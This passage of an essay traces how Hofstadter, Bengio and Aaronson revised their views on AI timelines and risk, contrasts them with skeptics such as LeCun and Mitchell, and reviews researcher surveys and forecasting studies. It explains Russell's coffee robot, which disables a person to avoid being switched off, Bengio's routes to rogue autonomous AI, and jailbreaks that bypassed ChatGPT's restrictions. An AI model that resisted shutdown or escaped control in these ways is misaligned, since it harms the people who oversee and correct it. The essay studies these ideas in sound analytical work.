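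Brooks objected that the bots were piggybacking on human thought, because they had learned from what people had written about their lives without living through any of it. Hofstadter replied that artificial brains don't have to fit inside a skull, and that they were improving at an astounding rate while human intelligence wasn't. His reply doesn't address the objection, since a system that improves quickly may still be borrowing all its wisdom. But if it solves new problems with that wisdom, the borrowing may not matter much for what it can do. Brooks ended up holding his limitationist view "a lot less fervently than I did last week."

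Brooks's opinion of the experts had changed that week. When technology executives predicted human-level AI, he usually told himself that they didn't really understand the human mind. He couldn't say that about Hofstadter. He had some reason to take Hofstadter's view seriously, since Hofstadter wanted to find the machines shallow, and people's admissions are more believable when they go against their hopes. But Hofstadter had feared since at least 2014 that the machines would turn out not to be shallow, and his forecasts had often been wrong. Brooks could also have tried some analogies on the same chatbots himself.

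Near the end of his conversation with Kim, Hofstadter brought up an interview with Hinton, whom he called probably the most central person in the development of these systems. He recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his life's work, and that the new developments might be as important as the wheel. Hofstadter therefore knew of Hinton's reversal before he made his own public, so the two reversals are not fully independent evidence.

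If hearing one such expert would triple the odds you give to human-level AI arriving soon, hearing two who had reached their views separately and from different evidence should multiply those odds by nine. If one was only repeating the other, the odds should only triple. Hofstadter falls somewhere in between. His fears were much older than Hinton's, he had tried the systems himself, and his reasons, which were about analogy and meaning, do not draw on Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn. But he was reacting to the same few chatbots, and the two numbers he gave Kim, five years and twenty, are the ends of the range Hinton had given in May.

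## Bengio and Aaronson, 2009 to 2023

Hinton's example influenced Scott Aaronson and Yoshua Bengio less than it influenced Hofstadter. Aaronson took a job at OpenAI in June 2022, almost a year before Hinton left Google. In March 2023, when Hinton was only starting to give interviews on the subject, Bengio signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Aaronson and Bengio both wrote in some detail about what they had believed before and where they thought they had gone wrong.

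### Bengio and the coffee robot

Bengio started doing research in 1986, and for most of his career he gave little thought to the harm AI might do, because his systems were so far from human abilities. As companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to worry about discrimination and autonomous weapons. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of superhuman machines. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he understood the argument intellectually but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably be quite different from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

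That October, Bengio discussed the argument in public. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written in Scientific American that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell objected in a comment on LeCun's Facebook post about the article, and Bengio asked LeCun to respond. The Next Web (2019) covered the exchange as a debate over whether AI would "rise up and murder us all". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the full text.

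Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. With probability p, someone nearby will switch it off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, going straight for it earns 1 − p on average, while pressing the button first earns 1. The best plan is therefore to press the button, however small p is, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving.

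Zador replied that people would retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability q, pressing the button is worth 1 − q, so the robot should press it only if q is smaller than p. LeCun said that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out a safeguard. With a penalty c for hurting anyone, pressing is worth 1 − c, which is worse than not pressing if c is larger than p. Both replies work for this robot, but Russell was worried about harms that nobody thinks to penalize. LeCun had just given him an example by mentioning that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective.

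Other researchers have tried to prove more general versions of Russell's point. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. The coffee robot example still shows that a machine can have a reason to resist people without any instinct for it, which LeCun and Zador overlooked in their article.

Bengio summed up both sides and placed himself between them. He thought everything depended on whether people could give machines the right values. He was not sure they could, but he called it "reasonable to think we will be able to in the future" and said such machines were "not for tomorrow". He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not, given what was at stake. He also raised a danger the others had hardly discussed, that even if safe designs existed,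 one stupid or greedy person might release a dangerous AI, which would not have to be superintelligent to do great harm.

Bengio was never much of a risk skeptic. In the August essay he wrote that it had "never even crossed my mind" that some code should not be in everyone's hands. He was probably being a little hard on himself, since in the 2019 exchange he had already described why it might matter who gets hold of a powerful AI. But he seems not to have applied that idea to his own field's habit of publishing its methods.

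### The missing ingredient

Bengio based his timeline on his view that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive thinking but poor at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists sometimes call system 1 and system 2. He had spent almost a decade trying to improve their deliberate reasoning.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, which seemed to confirm it was a long way from system 2. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how often it did well. He decided that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better than ChatGPT, although its basic design had probably not changed. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved the improvement with more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. Several researchers, including Bengio, had argued in print that reasoning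 would need new ingredients.

He also had some evidence that outsiders lacked, from over two years of work on a new way of training large networks. If scale had already closed part of the gap and his method might close the rest, a timeline of "decades to centuries" no longer made sense. Time described his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reported that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, but his own account suggests that the alarm built up more gradually.

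Bengio's reversal therefore rests on different evidence from Hinton's. Bengio gave up the belief that AI was missing a big piece, while Hinton gave up the belief that brains learn better than computers. The two reversals are not completely independent, because Bengio cites Hinton's May 2023 lecture in Cambridge for the argument that machines as intelligent as people would soon surpass them. Bengio had already signed the pause letter before that lecture.

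In the August essay, Bengio gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, "with 90% confidence". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published the same year, he gave the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence, and said his old range had been 20 to 100 years. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said AI researchers had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50.

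The old figures roughly agree. The new range is surprisingly narrow, because being 90% sure of it leaves at most a 10% chance that human-level AI takes longer than 20 years or never arrives. Only months earlier, Bengio had considered a longer wait quite likely, and in the FAQ he also said that superhuman AI might still be decades away. Progress had just shown that his forecasts were unreliable, which was a reason to take early dates seriously but also to be less than 90% sure of the new range.

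Bengio also tried to explain why he had paid so little attention before. People want to believe that they are good and that their work helps others, he wrote, so they dismiss the thought that it might be terribly destructive, or find comfort in arguments against it. He told the BBC that this possibility was hard to face for someone who had built his identity around doing something useful for humanity. The BBC reported in its headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that.

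This bias can't be the whole explanation. Russell's arguments were the same in 2019 as in 2023, and Bengio had just as much of his life invested in AI in both years. He changed his mind when the machines improved, which suggests that he had mostly been relying on his timeline. His attachment to the work may better explain why he did so little after accepting that Russell had found a possible existential risk. But Bengio's bias doesn't show whether Russell was right. Bengio warned that biases were probably still affecting him. He wrote that he thought constantly of his 20-month-old grandchild, which may have led him to exaggerate the danger.

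### How a rogue AI might arise

In the spring of 2023 Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out that May why this could be catastrophic. He called an AI potentially rogue if it acts on its own and might do catastrophic harm to much of humanity. His argument, slightly condensed, goes like this:

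1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Given the first two premises, someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own.
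4. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people.
5. Nobody knows how to provide that guarantee. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people know how to build a superintelligent one.

Rejecting the first premise requires believing that intelligence needs something supernatural or depends on the material a brain is made of. The second premise is mostly Hinton's argument about weight sharing. Bengio grants that evolution has given brains some useful tricks for learning that current AI lacks. But like Hinton, he points out that evolution had far less energy to work with, so it could not try many of the designs that engineers can.

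As Bengio says, step four more or less follows from the definitions. In his example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody told it clearly enough what counts as harm. The argument shows only that someone could build such a machine and that it could do this. Bengio accepts this, and he spends most of his essay on how it might actually happen.

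Someone might do it deliberately. A few people have always wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the means. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found prompts that bypassed its restrictions, so Bengio did not expect built-in rules to stop such people. A company or an army might also do it by accident, if its AI adopted a harmful subgoal while pursuing an ordinary goal. Bengio compares this to corporations. People want them to supply useful things without doing harm, but the law requires only that they make money legally, and powerful companies find loopholes or lobby to change the law.

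Competition could also make AI systems gradually more autonomous. Hinton's evolutionary argument assumed that people had already lost control of the copying, while Bengio's explains how they could lose it. Companies and armies select the systems that perform best, and if more autonomous systems perform better, people will give up control a little at a time without intending to. This assumes that customers and generals will prefer autonomy to obedience when they have to choose.

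A harder objection is that a rogue AI would have opponents with AI of their own, which the second premise doesn't cover because it compares AI only with people. By the time one angry person could build a superintelligent AI, governments and large companies would probably have many, running on far more computers. LeCun had made a similar point in 2019, saying that a machine designed only to stop a rogue one would win every time if it had similar computing power.

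In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs would help if they were about as capable as the rogue AI, but people would first have to know how to make them safe. His greatest fear is that someone finds an improved algorithm that, at full scale, produces a system far ahead of all others for a while. That is a good answer if progress comes in sudden jumps, but the defenders have a much better chance if progress is steady, and Bengio says slow growth would give society time to adapt.

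The FAQ also offers a way to see how much depends on this. Bengio asks readers for four probabilities. A is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B and C both assume that A is true. B is that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C is that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defenses protect everyone anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

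P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

As an invented example, someone who answers 50%, 60%, 50% and 90% gets 0.8 for the bracket and a risk of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%. If the same person gave defenses a 50% chance of working instead of 90%, the risk would be 20%. Two people can therefore agree about everything in Bengio's five steps and still differ fivefold about the danger.

Defenses also have to stop every attempt. Suppose they stop any single attempt 99% of the time and a hundred people try independently. The chance that all hundred attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is why Bengio wanted to restrict who can use such systems. He estimated that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost as much.

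### The pause letter and AI without goals

The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Bengio emphasized that laboratories would not have to stop all AI research. In his May essay he went further and suggested that a ban on giving autonomy to systems beyond GPT-4's abilities "would be a good start". He also wanted neutral international organizations to develop the most powerful systems, and acknowledged that this would slow open science, which he had always valued.

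Bengio also changed the direction of his research. For years he had tried to make neural networks reason deliberately. He now argued that the safest AI would have "no agency at all, only a scientific understanding of the world". It would have no goals, and would answer questions by assigning each possible answer the probability that the evidence supports. Two years later he was still pursuing the idea, under the name "Scientist AI" (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*).

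Bengio saw that this plan had an obvious weakness, because anyone could write a program that kept asking such a system what to do next and then did it. In the spring of 2023, a program called Auto-GPT had done this with OpenAI's models, turning a chatbot into an agent that set its own subgoals. Bengio thought this was harmless only because the chatbot was not yet clever enough. A method for building safe AI would therefore not be enough without rules that made people follow it.

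In 2019 Bengio had thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to align AI with their values, but in 2023 he was much less sure. For him, as for Hofstadter, a shorter timeline made the danger greater as well as nearer, because researchers who may well solve a hard problem in a century may not solve it in ten years. He did not report any discovery that made alignment itself look harder.

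### Uncertainty in the exponent

Aaronson started out more skeptical than Bengio. In 2008 he reviewed a book by Ray Kurzweil in a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that if forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though a surprise was always possible. At 12 he had tried to write a program that could hold a conversation, but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. Later he programmed robot soccer players at Cornell, where he studied with Bart Selman, and learned much more about passing a ball than about intelligence.

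His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to look for an easier question that had to be answered first, and to hedge when asked how long the original one would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning for years about superhuman AI, replied under the post that it is very hard to predict when a breakthrough will come. He said Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of AI's key with "a positive knowledge of its difficulty".

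Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a conversation in 2009. Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and it could plausibly take thousands of years. When Yudkowsky was incredulous, Aaronson repeated it. A reader of Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* asked what people could do that computers were unlikely to do within 20 years. Aaronson answered, "Write your comment." ChatGPT could write one 13 years later. In the same discussion, Aaronson said that it would be sensible for anyone who believed that superhuman AI was near, and that people could still influence how it turned out, to become obsessed with it, but he didn't believe it was near.

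Aaronson changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic". In June 2022, he announced that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. In the announcement, *OpenAI!*, he wrote that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had "recalibrated my understanding" of what the world would be like for the rest of his life. The leave lasted two years, and his projects included watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a chatbot's text so that people can later tell where it came from.

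Hofstadter published his nonsense questions in The Economist that same month. He and Aaronson had discussed GPT-3 by email with several other people, including the cognitive scientists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) reported that Pinker, Marcus, Hofstadter and Ernest Davis had on the whole been more impressed by its blunders. Aaronson reached his conclusion about a year before Hofstadter did, though both had the same program to look at. This may be because Hofstadter had a detailed theory of what a mind needs, which GPT-3 didn't seem to fit, while Aaronson had claimed only that nobody could see the way to human-level AI and could more easily accept that somebody had found part of it.

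### The burden of proof

In December 2023, people who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity shared the old podcast on Twitter to ridicule Aaronson. He replied in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong and went over it every day. But he defended his younger self, writing that hardly anyone had predicted what neural networks would do after 2012. Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary "key" to AI, and hadn't foreseen that making networks bigger would be enough. Kurzweil had done better, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe he had used a sound method to reach them. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he should have predicted the outcome.

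Misha Belkin, a specialist in the theory of machine learning, agreed with Aaronson in the comments. Belkin recalled that researchers around 2010 thought they understood learning fairly well, and that their theory suggested such progress should be impossible for the foreseeable future. Another commenter, Peter Norvig, had long doubted Kurzweil's reasoning, which seemed to amount to extending curves, but he admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own. Aaronson added that in 2014 it had occurred to him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying.

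His defense is convincing as far as it goes, since he could not have known that ChatGPT was coming. But he didn't need to know that to give early arrival a reasonable probability, and his own phrase about the exponent shows why. It means that he did not know whether the wait was closer to ten years, a hundred or a thousand. Suppose that the wait is 10ˣ years, and that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 4. The average wait is then about 1,450 years, which sounds very much like Aaronson in 2009. Yet the probability of arrival within 30 years is

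(log₁₀ 30 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six, and within a century it is one in three. The limits of 10 and 10,000 years are invented, and different ones would give different answers. Still, someone who was really this uncertain would have had to take the next few decades seriously, and "thousands of years" was a misleading summary of the uncertainty.

Aaronson similarly wrote that his mistake was to put the burden of proof on people who said a dramatic change would happen, but not on people who said it wouldn't. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but in practice he had assumed that things would stay much the same. He added that most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. Yudkowsky had told him nearly the same thing in 2008.

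Most predictions of dramatic change are wrong, and this lesson doesn't tell anyone which ones to take seriously. Aaronson had spent years demanding proof from people who promised that quantum computers would soon transform finance and machine learning. That habit served him well there, and he thought events had largely vindicated him, but it served him badly on AI.

In his August essay, Bengio suggests separating what a scientist should claim from what people should prepare for. His example comes from Leo Szilard, who recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Both men could accept that estimate, but Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. In 2009 Aaronson could likewise have kept refusing to predict human-level AI while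 agreeing that more people should prepare for it. In his 2008 post, he did accept that it was fine for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, as others worry about asteroids.

### Two percent

Aaronson's view of the danger changed much less than his timeline. In early 2023 he wrote that he might accept up to a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for his estimate of the risk from AI. In his March post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them, but also gave about 2% as the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution".

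By December he was attaching the 2% to something narrower, the classic scenario in which a superintelligent machine kills everyone in pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips. He gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI was involved in one way or another, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything. He joked that he had found the number by taking the geometric mean of what his friends who worried about AI would consider sane, about 50%, and what all his other friends would, about 0.1%:

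√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

Aaronson gave an argument for a low figure. The usual case for expecting a takeover relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Aaronson accepted that a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips, but thought it would take some effort to produce one. He argued that learning had improved people's goals as well as their abilities and had helped to end slavery. He also argued that the more moral side in the Second World War had attracted most of the best scientists. He found it hard to believe that a machine could master moral philosophy without ever using it to question its goal of making paperclips.

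But people start with some sympathy for others, which education can build on, and a machine without any wouldn't necessarily acquire it by reading. The historical evidence is also mixed. As one of Aaronson's commenters pointed out, German universities were among the best in the world before the Nazis took over. Aaronson made a stronger point when he asked what ChatGPT's goal was. One could say that it is to be helpful, to predict the next token, both, or neither, and future systems might also lack the single fixed goal that the paperclip story depends on. Bengio's argument doesn't require such a goal, because a person could give the machine a murderous one.

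Aaronson also gave what he called an emotional answer. He had been a gifted child whom other children bullied and schools held back, and he had built his life around opposing people who fear intelligence. Now his friends were asking him to fear something *because* it was intelligent. Bengio had also described how his own life had shaped his opinions, but he treated that influence as a bias to correct, while Aaronson mostly did not try to correct his.

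Aaronson had felt this way before the language models arrived. In the 2008 post he had written that if witty and original machines made people obsolete, he would "salute our new overlords". In March 2023 he wasn't sure whether he would side with the humans. His case shows that someone can move a predicted date forward by centuries and remain fairly calm. But he did not consider the matter settled. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that since he had failed to see as far ahead as they had, "the least I can do is update." His 2% estimate of the chance of extinction is low only compared with his friends' estimates. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 160 million deaths.

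## People who saw the same results and did not change

The stories of well-known converts such as Hofstadter, Hinton, Bengio and Aaronson don't show how often the same results left people unmoved. Suppose fifty eminent skeptics tried GPT-4 in 2023 and five reversed their views. Reporters would want to interview all five, but few would interview the other 45, because an unchanged opinion isn't news. A reader who relied on the interviews would conclude that the whole profession had changed its views. This is a selection effect, in which the cases we hear about aren't typical of all the cases.

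### Yann LeCun

LeCun makes a good comparison because he had much in common with the people who changed their minds. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had worked on neural networks for almost as long as Hinton, and was chief AI scientist at Meta, which built its own language models. In June 2023 he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

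LeCun doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, and he also doubted that human-level AI would be dangerous. One of his arguments for the first view was about errors. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that there is no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of being correct. Training can reduce the error rate, but as long as it stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. LeCun concluded that AI needed a different design, with a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions and lets the system plan.

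The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but a model can notice and correct its own errors. The formula also implies that longer answers are less reliable, yet developers made models much better at hard problems by training them to reason at length before answering. A defender of LeCun could reply that this works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and that no robot yet handles an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a child does.

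His other argument was about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. In his view most of what people know about the world comes from seeing and acting in it, and text leaves this out. Hinton, who thought digital networks might learn better than brains because their copies can share weights, drew nearly the opposite lesson from how much chatbots know. LeCun's sum has the same flaw as comparing a spoken sentence with an update to PaLM, since it measures the size of the message. A child who stares at a wall for a second receives two million bytes and learns almost nothing. Children who are blind from birth also learn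 to reason perfectly well, though they do have touch and hearing.

In early 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. Within about a year chatbots were getting this right. Success on one question is weak evidence, especially after a famous scientist has discussed it online, but LeCun had meant it to illustrate a whole class of knowledge that he thought models could not learn from text.

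LeCun's case against the danger from AI doesn't depend on any of this. In his 2019 exchange with Russell, he had argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. By 2023 he was also comparing AI to jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before they existed. Engineers built them, found the faults and made them extremely reliable over decades. He expects AI to improve in the same way, with guardrails built into its objectives.

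The obvious objection is that this method works only if people survive the failures. Engineers can learn from a crash that kills hundreds of people, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. LeCun would say that machines will first be about as clever as a rat or a cat, and that their failures will be small at that stage. That is a good answer if progress is gradual and weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but testers would learn little about deception from a system that is incapable of it.

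LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and in early 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end on the path to superintelligence. He has never claimed that human-level AI is impossible, so he could be completely wrong about language models without having to change his view of how dangerous AI is.

### Melanie Mitchell

Mitchell's doubts in 2023 were largely about measurement. When a person passes the bar exam, we can assume they can also follow a client's story and notice when part of it is missing, because nearly everyone who passes can. A language model may pass for other reasons, such as having seen similar questions in training, in which case its score is weaker evidence that it has those skills.

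Mitchell and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles that people find easy. In one set, a few colored grids change according to a rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. People got 91% right and GPT-4 got 33%. Mitchell and Martha Lewis also tested GPT models on Copycat's letter-string puzzles with the alphabet shuffled. If the alphabet begins d, q, a, m, then dqa should change to dqm for the same reason that abc changes to abd. The GPT models did worse with the shuffled alphabet, while people still did well.

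Other researchers replied that GPT-4 could solve such problems if it was allowed to run a program that counted positions in the new alphabet, so it may have understood the analogy but miscounted. Mitchell and her colleagues found that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people on text versions of the grid puzzles, but that the rules it gave for its answers relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to work. She now recommends testing AI as psychologists test babies and animals, with controls that rule out tricks. Her objection has narrowed since 2023, from the models' wrong answers to how they reach the right ones.

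She thinks the stories about AI takeover combine traits that don't go together. A machine that turned the world into paperclips would have to understand people well enough to outwit all of them, yet misunderstand what they meant when they asked for paperclips. The standard reply is that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a good con artist understands his victims. This answers the point about misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that anyone's training methods would produce such a machine.

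Mitchell also says that forecasts of extinction are speculation, with no evidence to support the numbers. If so, there is no evidence for a number near zero either. Aaronson admitted to a similar mistake about timelines.

### Distraction and slow adoption

Aidan Gomez was a 20-year-old intern at Google when he helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. In May 2023, as head of the AI company Cohere, he told O'Brien that the warnings relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning." He thought talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was harming practical policy work. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off."

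Gomez sold language models, so he had a commercial reason to play down their dangers, but Margaret Mitchell had no such reason. Both objected to where attention goes, and they could be right even if the risk of extinction were high. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, answers a Nature editorial that had called warnings of extinction fearmongering. It argues that when the possible harm is this great, the bar for taking a concern seriously should be low, and that a journal could not have the expertise to dismiss scientists like Russell with such certainty. That is a good answer to people who dismiss the risk, but it leaves open how to divide money and political effort between a harm that is happening and one that may never happen, which was closer to Gomez and Margaret Mitchell's concern.

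In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a skeptical argument that could hold even if models become much better. They distinguish what a model can do from what people let it do. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work before they saw much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and power companies to adopt AI just as slowly, since mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. That would give people time to keep control by ordinary means, such as limiting a system's permissions and auditing its actions.

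Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is vulnerable on whether competition will push people into giving up control, a point on which Bengio's was strong. They can point out that letting a chatbot run a power grid is very different from letting it draft an email, and has been much slower to happen. Both sides accept that the models will improve, but they disagree about how institutions behave under pressure, and improvements in the models can't settle that disagreement.

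### Two surveys, before and after ChatGPT

A handful of prominent people can't show how common their views are. The research group AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and again in October 2023, after both were out.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
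| Even odds that machines beat people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that all occupations are fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that people's inability to control AI causes this | 10% | 10% |

The first date moved by 13 years in just over a year. It had hardly moved in the previous six years, which included the release of GPT-3. Respondents in 2016 gave an estimate of 45 years, or 2061. Ordinary researchers therefore revised their timelines at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio, but by much less, and the researchers' median estimates of the danger did not change.

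There is nothing inconsistent about this. The questions about extinction in the table had no deadline. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster, whenever it comes, can bring its arrival forward by 13 years and still say 5%, as Marta did with her 30%. But Hofstadter and Bengio thought that a faster arrival made things more dangerous. If many researchers had agreed with them, the medians should have risen. (Medians can hide movement, since some people may have gone up while others went down.)

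In the last two rows, the second question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its true probability can't be higher. The estimate is twice as high because different people answered each question and because mentioning a loss of control makes people think of it. In the later survey, the two dates in the table are also 69 years apart, even though they are for nearly the same achievement. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to illustrate the problem. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably say one in six, but if they ask whether a star *could* come up, you might say four in six. People who interpret the questions differently can give very different numbers even if they agree about the die.

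Low response rates are another problem. In 2023, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Take 40% as an example. With a response rate of 15%, the people known to hold this view are

0.15 × 0.40 = 6%

of everyone invited. If none of the others agreed, the true share would be 6%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The truth is probably much nearer to 40% than to either extreme, and AI Impacts tried to limit bias by saying little about the contents in its invitations. But people who worry about AI may still have been readier to answer.

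Melanie Mitchell made a related criticism in April 2023, when advocates were telling the public that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. She pointed out that the 2022 figure they relied on came from 162 of the more than 4,000 people AI Impacts had contacted. The 2023 survey gave similar results with many more respondents, which addresses the small sample but not the possibility that people who chose to reply differ from those who didn't. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that an aggregate forecast can shift just because different people are making it. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so some of the 13 years may come from the wider pool.

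### Eight weeks of argument

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found a large disagreement about AI between specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

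Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't met anyone who could explain the danger properly. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, when Hinton left Google. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers. The skeptics typically spent 80 hours reading, arguing online and talking on video calls, while the concerned participants typically spent 31.

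Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, and none credited the skeptics with a better argument about AI itself.

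By the end, each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't fully explain their disagreement. They also agreed about AI's long-run capabilities. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

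The skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, including the very difficult task of killing people in every remote corner of the world. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%,

which happens to be where the skeptics started. Many in the concerned group thought that *survival* would require many things to go right. Four such things with a 93% chance each give

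1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%,

which is where they started. These steps are invented, but they show how much depends on which outcome people treat as the one that needs explaining. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fate of the large mammals that lived on most continents before people arrived.

The strict definition explains only a little of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The gap narrowed to 30% and 40% when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being. Many of the skeptics were therefore not risk skeptics in the ordinary sense. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

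*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, also found that people differed mainly in their beliefs about cause and effect and their forecasts, rather than in their morals. If so, evidence should help reduce disagreement, and Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out which evidence would do so.

### Events that would move the skeptics

The participants proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They then estimated how likely each of the most promising events was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives the skeptics' median estimates for some of these events, and the status of each event in early December 2026.

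| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
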